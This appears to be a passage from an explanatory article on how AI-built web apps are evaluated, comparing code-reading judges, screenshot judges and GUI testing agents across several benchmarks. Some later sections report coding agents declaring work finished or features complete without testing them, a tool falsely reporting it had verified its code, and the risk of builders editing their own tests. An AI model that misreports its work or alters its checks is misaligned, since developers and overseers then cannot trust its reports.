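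So the two are equally good only if both kinds of error matter equally. For someone deciding whether to release an app, a false pass may be much worse than a false fail, which makes the agent the better choice. GPT-4.1 may be better if each false fail sends a developer looking for a bug that isn't there. A pass from the agent deserves more trust than one from GPT-4.1, but a fail from the agent deserves less. When the agent reported that a task was infeasible, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4.1.

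The equal accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks, 56 percent of which were feasible. If 90 percent of an app's features worked and each evaluator's error rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would be right about 87 percent of the time and the agent only 71 percent, because the agent more often marks working features as broken. If only 20 percent of the features worked, the agent would be right 79 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 63 percent. As AI systems write better pages, the measured accuracy of an agent with this error pattern will therefore fall, even if the agent hasn't changed.

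### Where the errors come from

The most common fault among the 223 infeasible tasks, with about 80 cases, was an element that was present but did not work, such as a text field that a visitor couldn't edit. In about 69 others, the element was missing, and in 34 the visitor could not complete an earlier step that the task depended on. For example, nobody could answer a quiz question because the page had failed to import the quiz.

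A reader looks for code that seems to do what the task describes. If it finds a function for importing quizzes and another for choosing answers, it is likely to mark the task as passed. But relevant code can still be wrong, like the delete handler on the to-do page in the first section. Working code usually looks relevant too, so a reader rarely marks a working feature as failed.

The agent has the opposite problem. A working page looks broken to it if it fails to find the right control, operate it or recognise the result. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the agent had to press a "regenerate" button. The button was visible in the screenshot, but the agent did not find it and concluded that the task was infeasible.

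More recent agents still have this weakness. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) examined how nine agents failed at browser tasks. Three of the agents worked only from what was on the screen, and two of those three failed mainly by repeating an action that wasn't working. This accounted for 72 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's. The agents were trying to complete tasks rather than judge websites, but an evaluator that gets stuck this way could easily report that the site is broken.

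Agents that control the browser through code can make similar errors. The testing agent in *From Runnable to Shippable* judged ten working apps and ten broken ones, with two tests for each. It was right in all 20 tests of the broken apps but wrongly rejected the working ones in 5 of 20 tests. In three of those five, its instruction for finding an element matched nothing on the page, and in the other two it objected to a minor difference. The sample is small, but this agent, like UI-TARS-1.5, erred toward rejecting software that works.

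A few of the infeasible tasks in WebDevJudge-Unit, about 12, are infeasible because the test itself is wrong and the expected result makes no sense. In one, the visitor scrolls up to older chat messages, and the expected result is that this logs the visitor out. An evaluator should fail such a task, but the verdict doesn't reflect the quality of the page. *DiagEval* (2026), covered in a later section, uses the same 502 tasks to test newer agents and a method for checking their failures.

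### Different wording, same function

Some errors have little to do with whether the judge reads or clicks. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of evaluator often fail to recognise what they call functional equivalence, where a page meets a requirement in a way the rubric's author did not foresee.

In Li and colleagues' main example, the rubric for a grading page requires a row labelled "Demonstration" with a star rating. The page has a row with stars, but it is labelled "Presentation". The instructions were to accept an equivalent feature even if its text differed. A human passed the page, but both the model reading the code and the GUI agent failed it. In another example, GPT-4.1 accepted categories that differed from those in the rubric, while DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. Li and colleagues don't count such cases, so it is unclear how much of the gap between models and humans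 comes from reading the rubric too literally.

Some of the judge's errors come from the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubric trees from the request alone, and for general requests it sometimes invented details that the user didn't ask for. A judge that applies such a rubric correctly marks a page down for lacking those details, even though the user left the choice open. The same problem can arise when evaluating changes to existing software, where *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a criterion can require a detail the task doesn't specify and so penalize a valid alternative.

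Newer judges also have this problem. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that explained how to filter out matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary measure. Telling judges to be more flexible is risky, because they can also be too lenient. In another case from the paper, DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted output in English because the user had written in English, even though the rubric required Chinese.

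### Combining the two

GPT-4.1 seldom fails a working feature, and the agent passes far fewer broken ones, so using both ought to work better than using either alone. Li and colleagues tried a simple combination in which a dynamic check counts as passed if either the reader or the agent passes it. Agreement with the experts rose from 65.0 to 66.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3 to 67.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Each gain is about eight more pairs out of 654, which could be chance.

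This rule can correct only the reader's false fails, which were rare. If the reader passes a broken feature, the agent's verdict can't change that, and the agent may add false passes of its own. On the 502 tasks, the rule would leave GPT-4.1's 97 false passes in place and at best remove the 28 false fails.

Requiring both to pass a feature isn't much better. If the errors of GPT-4.1 and the agent were independent of each other, the two rules would give roughly these results:

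| Rule | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if either passes | 121 | 8 | 74% |
| Pass only if both pass | 18 | 103 | 76% |

The errors are probably not independent, since some tasks are hard for any evaluator. But the calculation suggests that voting mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. To do much better, a combined judge has to determine which is wrong when the reader and the agent disagree.

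In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave a single judge both kinds of evidence instead of merging two verdicts. They collected 412 requirements from people who were building games with AI agents, mostly by rewriting the users' complaints. For example, a complaint that the player fell through platforms became the requirement that the player can stand on them. A judge with access to the code then decided whether the game met each requirement, with or without playing it.

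As the judge, GPT 5.6 Sol recognised 71.1 percent of the broken requirements when it could play the game, up from 63.0 percent from code alone, and 92.1 percent of the working ones, up from 91.0 percent. Interaction therefore reduced false passes without adding false fails, unlike in WebDevJudge-Unit. One likely reason is that the judge still had the code, while UI-TARS-1.5 did not. But Chi and colleagues also used a newer model, paused the game while the model was thinking, and allowed it to answer that it could not verify a requirement, any of which could have prevented false fails.

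The gains were smaller when the judge had to predict which of two web pages a visitor would prefer. On 6,858 pairs without ties, Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6 percent of the time from code alone. A screenshot raised this to 67.6 percent, and a recording of an agent using the page raised it to 69.1 percent. Neither addition made a significant difference for another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model is good at reading code but makes poor use of pictures. As in BigCodeArena, each label is a single visitor's vote, which limits how accurate any judge can be.

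Chi and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the votes. It was right 69.7 percent of the time with only the code and 69.0 percent with only a screenshot and recordings of an agent at work. Across all their judges, the average gain from recordings over code and a screenshot was largest for simulations (2.8 points) and games (1.7 points), where much of what matters happens only while the program is running.

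## Scores from code, screenshots and use compared: RealDevWorld

In WebDevJudge, an agent that clicked through pages was no more accurate than models that read the code. But two months earlier, in August 2025, Bian and colleagues had reported that their agent came much closer to the verdicts of professional testers than a model that scored the code or one that scored screenshots. Part of that difference came from what the researchers asked each judge to rate, however, and the agent did much worse in a 2026 retest.

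The framework is called RealDevWorld. It consists of a set of app-building tasks, RealDevBench, and a testing agent, AppEvalPilot.

### From a request to a verdict

RealDevBench has 194 tasks. Half are for sites that mainly display something, such as a portfolio, and the rest are for data analyses, games and dashboards. Each task has a short description and a list of features, and many include files to use. One task is for a personal finance tracker and comes with a spreadsheet of a year's income and spending. Its six features include a monthly trend chart, a pie chart of spending by category and a way to export a monthly report.

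AppEvalPilot first has a language model write 15 to 20 test cases from the request. The model is instructed to cover every requirement and to test functions, not appearance. For a portfolio site, the cases might check whether the CV downloads as a PDF and whether the navigation bar stays in place during scrolling.

The agent then opens the app and works through the cases with simulated mouse and keyboard input, using screenshots and the page description for screen readers. For each case, it reports a pass, a fail or "uncertain", with its evidence. A final model call turns each report into a verdict.

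Some of the agent's instructions make particular errors more likely. It must "trust your operations completely" and conclude that a function is missing if the expected result doesn't appear, so a misplaced click leads to a false fail. Another instruction lets it test one of several similar items, such as social media links, and assume the others work, which can lead to false passes.

### Agreement with professional testers

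To check the agent, Bian and colleagues used 49 of the tasks, with apps built by Lovable, a commercial app builder. Three quality-assurance specialists tested each app independently, and a senior tester reviewed their results. They produced two sets of labels.

For the first set, the specialists ran AppEvalPilot's own test cases by hand. The agent's verdicts matched theirs on 92 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for Browser-Use, the next best agent. The specialists passed about 65 percent of the cases, so an agent that passed every case would have matched them that often.

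These labels cover only the tests on AppEvalPilot's list. If the list left out a feature or included only the easiest input, the specialists' testing had the same gap, and the gap doesn't lower the 92 percent.

The second set of labels avoids this problem, so agreement with it is better evidence for the agent than the 92 percent. The specialists wrote three to five groups of their own tests for each feature on the list. The agent's feature scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.58 for Browser-Use. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match.) On average, the agent found that 73 percent of features worked, and the specialists found that 74 percent did.

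On the test cases, however, the agent was too lenient. It passed 74 percent of them, while the specialists passed 65 percent. This 9-point gap is about as large as the agent's total error rate of 8 percent, so nearly all of its errors must have been false passes. The gap can slightly exceed the error rate because of rounding or because the pass rates are averages over apps. The agent in WebDevJudge-Unit mostly made the opposite error.

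The paper's examples of errors show that an agent that can click may still pass a broken feature. One test case required a playlist of 10 to 15 songs, and the agent passed it after counting only three. On a travel blog, the requirement implied that a map should work, but the agent passed it because it was visible, which a judge could have checked from a screenshot. Other apps were hard for the agent to use. It couldn't hear the words that a spelling quiz read aloud, and in a space shooter the scene had changed by the time it decided what to press.

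The paper gives two figures for its main result. The abstract and the results table give an accuracy of 0.92, while the conclusion gives "up to 87%", which appears in none of the tables and may be left over from an earlier draft. The RealDevWorld website, *Real-World Development Capability Benchmark*, repeats the 92 percent but in one place calls it a correlation with experts, which is a different measure from accuracy.

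### Three scores for the same apps

Bian and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the 49 apps' code quality from their source files and their visual quality from screenshots. All scores were on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the code scores differed from the specialists' scores 2.79 times as much as the agent's scores did, and the screenshot scores 3.34 times as much.

They then applied the three methods, without human testers, to 11 systems on 54 tasks:

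| System | Score from code | Score from screenshots | Score from use (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (BoN-3) | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Lovable | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| MGX | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Bolt | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
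| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. Bolt scored higher than Lovable on code (0.69 to 0.58) and slightly higher on screenshots, but lower on use (0.54 to 0.74). Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored 0.41 on code, but their scores on use ranged from 0.31 to 0.53.

Even so, the three columns agree more than these examples suggest. Across the 11 systems, the scores from use correlate at about 0.85 with the scores from screenshots and 0.76 with those from code. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between bare language models and systems that build apps in several steps (Lovable, Bolt, OpenHands and the two versions of MGX). Among those five, the correlations fall to about 0.3 for screenshots and 0.5 for code. Five systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but screenshots seem to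 be enough to tell weak systems from strong ones and of little help in choosing among the strong ones.

Some of the gap between the two groups may come from how the apps were started rather than from their quality. Lovable, Bolt and MGX put their own apps online. For the other systems, Bian and colleagues started the apps with scripts and commands written by a language model. If an app fails to start, the agent can't pass any of its features, but a judge reading the code can still give it credit. The paper doesn't report how many apps failed to start.

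### What each judge had to rate

The agent and the specialists both judged whether features worked, while the screenshot judge rated how the app looked, using prompts from WebGen-Bench, a benchmark covered in the next section. An ugly calculator can add correctly, so an app can score low for looks and still work. The large deviation therefore shows that ratings of appearance are a poor substitute for tests of function, but it doesn't show how well a judge could assess function from screenshots if asked to.

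The code judge answered a question closer to the specialists'. It received the list of features and scored each one from 0 to 100, and a feature passed if it scored above 75. But functional correctness was worth only 25 points, with 25 for user experience, 20 each for maintainability and reliability, and 10 for security. A feature with full marks for correctness, user experience and reliability would have 70 points, so it would still need more than 5 points from maintainability and security to pass.

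The prompt also told the judge to aim for "minimal assessment scores". Harsh grading increases the deviation even if the judge can tell better apps from worse ones. A judge that scored every app exactly 0.2 below the specialists would deviate by 0.2 each time but correlate with them perfectly. Bian and colleagues report a correlation for the agent but not for the two static judges, so it's impossible to tell how much of the deviation comes from harshness.

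The researchers could have made a fairer comparison with the answers they already had. For each feature, they prompted the code judge to give a score and to answer yes or no on whether the code satisfied the requirement. The yes-or-no answers address almost the same question as the specialists' labels, but the researchers calculated the results from the scores. Li and colleagues, by contrast, asked their readers and their agent the same question.

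Another weakness is that all 49 apps in the validation came from Lovable. Apps from one builder probably have similar menus and layouts, so an agent that handles them well may do worse on others. The ranking is sound only if the agent is equally reliable on apps from the ten other systems, whose output no specialist checked. Bolt's score of 0.54, for example, could partly reflect working controls that the agent found hard to operate.

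### The company behind the winner

MGX, the system at the top of the table, belongs to DeepWisdom, the Chinese company where the paper's first author works. According to Cheng, in *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom released MGX in February 2025, and it competes with Lovable. DeepWisdom's founder, Chenglin Wu, is the paper's corresponding author. The paper lists DeepWisdom among the authors' affiliations but doesn't mention that it makes MGX, and the leaderboard on the project's website gives the organisation only as "MGX Team".

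MGX also leads only in the version marked "BoN-3", which scored 0.78. "BoN" usually stands for "best of N", so this is presumably the best of three attempts. No rival has a similar row. The ordinary version of MGX scored 0.60, well behind Lovable's 0.74. The paper doesn't explain how the best attempt was selected. If it was selected using AppEvalPilot's own scores, part of the 0.78 is luck, because the same test was used to pick the attempt and to grade it.

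However, Bian and colleagues published the lower score and validated their agent on a competitor's apps. Their conflict of interest is more reason to distrust the order of the top few systems than the comparison between methods, although AppEvalPilot is also their own product.

### The retest in 2026

Wu and another of the authors, Sirui Hong, tested AppEvalPilot again for *DiagEval*, which is mainly about a method for working out whether the app or the tester caused a failure. On 429 test cases from RealDevBench, AppEvalPilot was right 65.0 percent of the time with Gemini 3 Flash Preview as its underlying model and 69.9 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. The published counts are enough to work out both kinds of error:

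| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 69.9% |
| False passes, out of 91 broken | 18 | 25 |
| False fails, out of 338 working | 132 | 104 |
| Share of "fail" verdicts that were right | 36% | 39% |
| Share of "pass" verdicts that were right | 92% | 90% |

Marking every case as a pass would have been right 78.8 percent of the time, more often than the agent was with either Gemini or Claude. That approach would have missed all 91 broken cases, though, while the agent caught 73 with Gemini and 66 with Claude. Most of the agent's passes were correct, but well over half of the failures it reported were false alarms.

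The retest differed from the 2025 validation in several ways:

- **Apps.** Atoms built the apps, not Lovable. This is the new name of MGX, as Atoms states on its website, so this time the apps came from the authors' own company.
- **Selection.** The researchers removed cases where the app had failed completely when put online. Those are the easiest failures to recognise. The 2025 paper doesn't mention such a step.
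- **Labels.** Two test engineers labelled each case, and a reviewer helped to settle disagreements, in place of three specialists and a senior tester.
- **Agent.** It ran on newer models and had a limit of 20 steps. The 2025 paper gives a minimum of five steps but no maximum.

Newer models should have raised the agent's accuracy, if anything, and the larger share of working features doesn't explain the drop either. In 2025 the agent almost never failed a working feature, and it passed roughly a quarter of the broken ones. With the same error rates, it would have been right about 95 percent of the time on the new mix of working and broken features.

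The labels don't look bad enough to explain it. Before any review, the two engineers agreed on 92.3 percent of a larger pool of 662 cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.734, where 1 is perfect agreement. The step limit is a more plausible cause. An agent that runs out of steps before it sees the expected result is likely to report a failure, and false fails made up most of the new errors.

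The scores of two other agents fell by less than 4 points, which suggests that the new cases were not much harder in general. WebVoyager, running on Claude, scored 74 percent in 2025 and 70.4 percent in the retest with a newer Claude model. An agent based on UI-TARS scored 75 percent and then 71.3 percent, also with a change of model. AppEvalPilot fell by at least 22 points and lost its whole lead. The cause of its drop is therefore probably particular to AppEvalPilot, such as a set-up that suited the Lovable apps unusually well.

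The 2025 paper presented the agent as a new method, while the 2026 paper used it as a baseline for a newer one, so the 2026 researchers had less reason to get the best results from it. Running both set-ups on the same apps would show how much of the drop comes from the agent and how much from the apps.

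## Prewritten checklists carried out in a browser: WebGen-Bench and Vibe Code Bench

A language model wrote AppEvalPilot's test cases, and no person checked them. People can instead write or correct the tests in advance and apply the same ones to every AI system. This is difficult because nobody knows an app's layout or button names until the app exists.

*The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev and Turner, 2026) reports this problem in a benchmark for Ruby on Rails, a web app framework. In the early stages, the instructions specified parts of the code, so ordinary tests could rely on those parts. The latest stage includes whole apps built from product descriptions, so the tests have to work from outside the app, through a browser or web requests.

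### One feature, three tests

On the to-do page from the first section, Delete fails only on newly added items, so a test has to add an item and then delete it. As a Playwright script, the test could look like this:

```
await page.getByTestId("new-item").fill("Buy milk");
await page.getByTestId("add").click();
const milk = page.getByTestId("item").filter({ hasText: "Buy milk" });
await expect(milk).toHaveCount(1);
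await milk.getByTestId("delete").click();
await expect(milk).toHaveCount(0);
```

This script depends on an interface contract, an agreement with the builder about how the test will find elements on the page. The request has to specify, for example, that the text box has the hidden label "new-item" and each Delete button has "delete". If the builder complies, the script runs in seconds and gives the same verdict each time. But if an AI system builds a to-do list that works perfectly but gives the Delete buttons the hidden label "remove", the script returns a false fail.

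The same test in plain language needs no labels:

> **Task:** Add an item called "Buy milk" to the list, then delete that item.
> **Expected result:** "Buy milk" appears in the list after you add it and is gone after you delete it.

A GUI agent reads this, finds the controls itself and decides whether the result matches, so the test works on any layout, but the verdict depends on the agent.

Another option is to have an agent look at the finished page and write test code to fit it:

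```
// Locators: the agent fits these to the page
const box = document.querySelector("#task-input");
const addButton = document.querySelector("#add-task");
const milk = () => [...document.querySelectorAll("li")]
  .find(li => li.textContent.includes("Buy milk"));
const deleteButton = () => milk().querySelector(".delete");

// Actions and assertions: these stay the same
box.value = "Buy milk";
addButton.click();
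console.assert(milk(), "the new item appears");
deleteButton().click();
console.assert(!milk(), "the new item is gone");
```

A test uses a locator to find an element, and an assertion is a condition that must hold for the test to pass. All three tests would catch the fault on the to-do page.

### A design as the contract

If the builder has to copy a design, the result can be checked against that design. *VISTA* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses mockups of ten apps, with 128 pages in total. People marked 3,253 buttons, links and other controls on the mockups, after AI agents given the same job had often missed small ones. The evaluation program looks for a matching control near the same place on the generated page, then runs a fixed check of what the control does. It multiplies each control's position score by its behaviour score and averages the products.

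The checks don't need an AI judge, but they penalise a working control that is in an unexpected place. In one condition, the builders received only a text description, yet their score still depended on matching the layout of a mockup they never saw. When builders were shown pictures, GPT-5.5's apps looked the most like the designs among the four systems tested, but had the lowest average score for behaviour (0.283, compared with 0.336 for Claude Opus).

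### Plain-language tests in WebGen-Bench

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 website requests and 647 plain-language tests, between 4 and 11 per site. GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two doctoral students corrected them independently and then settled their differences. About half the tests cover functions such as forms and searches, and the rest cover how the site displays data or follows design instructions.

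The agent, WebVoyager running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, can interact with the site up to 15 times per test. It may try more than once, and then answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. If it reaches the limit, it has to answer from what it has seen so far. A PARTIAL counts as half:

accuracy = (YES + 0.5 × PARTIAL) / all tests

The best existing model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.8 percent, and a model that Lu and colleagues trained for the task scored 38.2 percent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the gap between kinds of test is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 52 percent on tests of design instructions and 17 percent on tests of functions, so a judge who only checked whether the colours matched the request would have rated its sites much higher.

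Three people repeated the tests by hand on sites built by three models, and a fourth person settled disagreements. The agent gave the same answer as the people on 86.1 to 94.4 percent of the tests, depending on the model. Most tests had failed, so an agent that always answered NO would have matched the people on roughly 60 to 70 percent. The agent ranked the three models in the same order as the people did, but it put DeepSeek-R1 1.4 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the people put it 4.1 points ahead.

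The tests can also be too easy to pass. In one, the agent searches for users with a certain skill, and the expected result is a list showing users who have it. A search box that ignores the query and lists everybody could also pass. To catch this, the test would also have to check that users without the skill are left out.

### Test code written for each page

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write the test code for its 326 tasks that involve generating a site. A language model first writes a checklist of actions and expected results, which then stays fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens the site in a browser, carries out the actions, and then writes JavaScript tests for the checklist items.

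If a test fails, the agent reads the site's code to find out why and tries again. It may change the locators but not the assertions, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the test until it matched whatever the page does. Lei and colleagues also discard any score that has no screenshot, test result or browser log to support it.

The rule about locators has a gap, because a locator also determines which button the test presses. If the assertion on the to-do page only required the list to get shorter, the agent could point the locator at an original item's Delete button and the test would pass. The version above avoids this because its assertion names the new item.

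The agent's agreement with people depended on the model that ran it. For generated sites, the correlation with human scores was 0.93 with Claude Opus 4.5 (at an average cost of $4.66 per task), 0.88 with Sonnet 4.5 ($2.34) and 0.76 with Haiku 4.5 ($1.02). Lei and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 to run the agent. It also came first in their ranking of models, with 67.4 points against 66.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the automatic and human rankings mostly differed by no more than one place, but an error of that size could still swap the top two.

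### The design of Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses plain-language tests on larger apps. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI system.) Its 100 specifications range from a habit tracker to a company's system for approving purchases. For 28 of the apps, the builder also has to connect an email service, the payment service Stripe, or both.

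The tests consist of 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps. A workflow is a task a user would do from start to finish, and each substep is one action or check. GPT-5 drafted the workflows, and two product managers revised them. Every tested feature must appear in the specification or follow clearly from it.

In a sample workflow for a social network, the agent signs up, writes one post about gardening and another about a book club, and searches for the gardening post's hashtag. It must confirm that the gardening post appears and the book club post doesn't, so a search that returns every post would fail.

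Each model had up to five hours to build an app, with access to a terminal and a browser. Tran and colleagues required particular tools and a standard way of starting the app, but they didn't prescribe the interface, such as what its buttons were called. They found that without the requirements, the apps were too varied to evaluate consistently.

The evaluator is the Browser Use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gets a new browser session for each workflow and can take up to 100 steps. A workflow passes if at least 90 percent of its substeps pass. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 apps in the test set. An app that doesn't start scores zero.

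Under the 90 percent rule, a workflow with fewer than ten substeps fails if any substep fails, but one with ten to nineteen can pass with one failure, even if the failed substep is the most important. Another sample workflow, with eleven substeps, is partly meant to check that a member is notified about a new follower, but only the last substep checks for the notification. An app that never sends one can pass the other ten substeps, or 91 percent, and so pass the workflow.

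### Scores of the 16 models

GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6 percent and GPT-5.2 with 53.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.0 percent, GLM-5, the best open-weight model, scored 23.4 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast came last with 1.2 percent. All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the best score possible today may be higher than 61.8 percent.

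The top two scores differ by less than either of their standard errors (4.7 and 4.4 points), but the larger gaps between models are clear. The models built the same 50 apps, so comparing them app by app could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Scores also varied widely between apps, so an average of 61.8 percent doesn't mean that a typical app was about 60 percent finished. Of the 250 apps from the five best models, 32 scored zero and 22 scored 100 percent. Of the 250 from the five worst models, 183 scored zero. Tran and colleagues found that better models differed from worse ones mainly in having fewer complete failures.

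Nearly all the sample workflows begin with signing up, so a broken sign-up page would probably make an app fail every workflow and score zero, even if the rest of it worked. In apps that started, problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right user role accounted for 20 percent of failed workflows, and missing features accounted for 47 percent. A zero is a fair measure of usefulness, because a user who can't sign up can't use the rest of the app, but it gives little indication of how much work remains, since the repair might take one line.

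### Changing the evaluator

To check the evaluator, Tran and colleagues took 18 apps, built by three models from six specifications. Three people carried out the workflows by hand, with two of them testing each app. Four models also tested the apps through Browser Use. The comparison covered 1,401 substeps, each marked as a pass or a fail. The table gives the share of substeps on which each evaluator agreed with each person:

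| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Reviewer A | – | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Reviewer B | 93.6% | – | 91.4% |

For three of the models, agreement with people came within several points of people's agreement with each other. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 36 percent of substeps on average. Because each substep had two possible answers, reversing all of GPT-5.2's verdicts would have given 64 percent agreement.

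Random mistakes would not produce a figure that far below half, but an evaluator that marked nearly every substep as failed could, if most of the substeps actually worked. The cost is consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.2 cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, so it may have given up early. The paper doesn't explain the result. A poor fit with the testing software is more likely than a lack of ability, because GPT-5.2 often used a browser while building its own apps and came third.

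The effect on a leaderboard could be large, because the 90 percent rule magnifies errors. Suppose an app performs all ten substeps of a workflow correctly, and the evaluator wrongly fails each substep with a probability of 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at most one substep fails is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74

This evaluator is right on 90 percent of the substeps but rejects a flawless workflow about a quarter of the time. If it wrongly failed 40 percent of the substeps, a flawless workflow would pass only 5 percent of the time. Every model would then score close to zero, and the differences between good and bad models would almost vanish. Scores on this benchmark are therefore comparable only if they come from the same evaluator.

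Using one evaluator for every model, as Tran and colleagues did, solves that problem but doesn't prevent bias. For instance, if Sonnet 4.5 could operate apps built by Claude models more easily, those models would have an advantage. The paper could have checked for this by breaking down agreement by the model that built the app, but it doesn't. No Claude model came first, but that doesn't rule out a smaller advantage.

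Tran and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 test each of the 18 apps five times. The standard errors of the average scores were only 1 to 3 points, so the evaluator was fairly consistent. Its agreement with people is better evidence that it was right, because an evaluator that made the same mistake every time would also be consistent.

Luck in building the apps mattered more. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19 percent when it built each of six apps five times, but the single set of six apps used for the repeated tests averaged 38 percent. Much of this luck should cancel out over 50 apps, but a company that tries a model on only a handful could easily misjudge it.

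### Builders that test their own work

Models that used the browser more while building apps scored higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser calls per app and accuracy was 0.72, both before and after Tran and colleagues controlled for building time. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09). GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per app and scored about 16 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, which made 9.4.

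Tran and colleagues interpret the browser calls as self-testing, which they say explains the gap between those two models. But the data don't establish a cause. With 16 models, a 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.90, and even that range depends on treating models from the same company as independent.

A stronger model may both write better code and use tools better, which would produce the correlation even if the testing didn't help. The cause could also run the other way, because a builder can't click through an app that won't start. All the models had strict instructions to test their apps in the browser, so the number of calls partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The builders could also use the browser to look up documentation, and three of the weaker models couldn't see images in it.

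A better test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a browser. The closest the paper comes is a trial on 20 apps in which Tran and colleagues turned off the builders' vision. Accuracy fell for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking. The builders could still operate the browser, so the trial measures the value of seeing the page rather than the value of testing it.

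### Features marked complete too early

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes what happens when a builder doesn't test its work. Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, with no memory of earlier ones. In later sessions, it often saw that some features existed and declared the whole job finished.

The remedy was a checklist much like those in the benchmarks. The first agent listed more than 200 features, many with steps such as clicking "New Chat" and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. It marked them all as failing, and later agents worked through them. But *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* also reports that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. *The Discipline Layer*, an account of the work by the software vendor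 Maxim AI, reports that the agent found bugs that weren't obvious from the code when it had to click through the app in a browser.

In that system, the builder also updates its own checklist. According to the conference site AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the checklist in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a plain document. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a builder will change the tests.

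In a later Anthropic post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) gives the testing to a separate agent. Rajasekaran first had Opus 4.5, working alone, build a program for making video games. The result looked right, but when Rajasekaran pressed play, the characters didn't respond to input. The code connecting them to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

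Rajasekaran then added a planner and an evaluator. Before the builder wrote each part, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running app with Playwright and reported faults. This time the game was playable. But the run cost over 20 times as much, and the planner had also written a much more detailed specification, so the improvement can't be credited to testing alone.

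The evaluator's reports are more direct evidence. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. A screenshot would have shown the timeline and the record button, but neither of these faults.

The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment before it was this useful. In early runs, it tested superficially, and it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Even after Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times, it missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth its cost only for work that the builder couldn't do reliably alone.

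Newer tools can also be wrong about their own work. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* is a November 2026 case study of a database app that Google AI Studio built with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tool reported after every round that it had verified its code, but testing by hand kept finding errors. The app worked satisfactorily only after repeated rounds of testing and correction.

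## Free exploration guided by code coverage: WebCraftBench

An agent that explores an app freely has no set end point, unlike a tester with a checklist, who is finished when every item has a verdict. If the agent stops too early, it may report that the app lacks a feature that was one menu away, but every extra step takes time and money. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) measures exploration by code coverage, and also uses coverage during the test to direct the agent toward parts of the app it hasn't reached.

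The benchmark's 369 requests come from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, a site where people vote between two AI-built apps. Half of the requests are no longer than 105 characters, and about 63 percent leave something unclear. Each request has about 14 acceptance criteria (5,088 in total), which are short statements of what the finished app should contain or do. Three language models drafted the lists of criteria, and people checked the merged version.

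### Four stages

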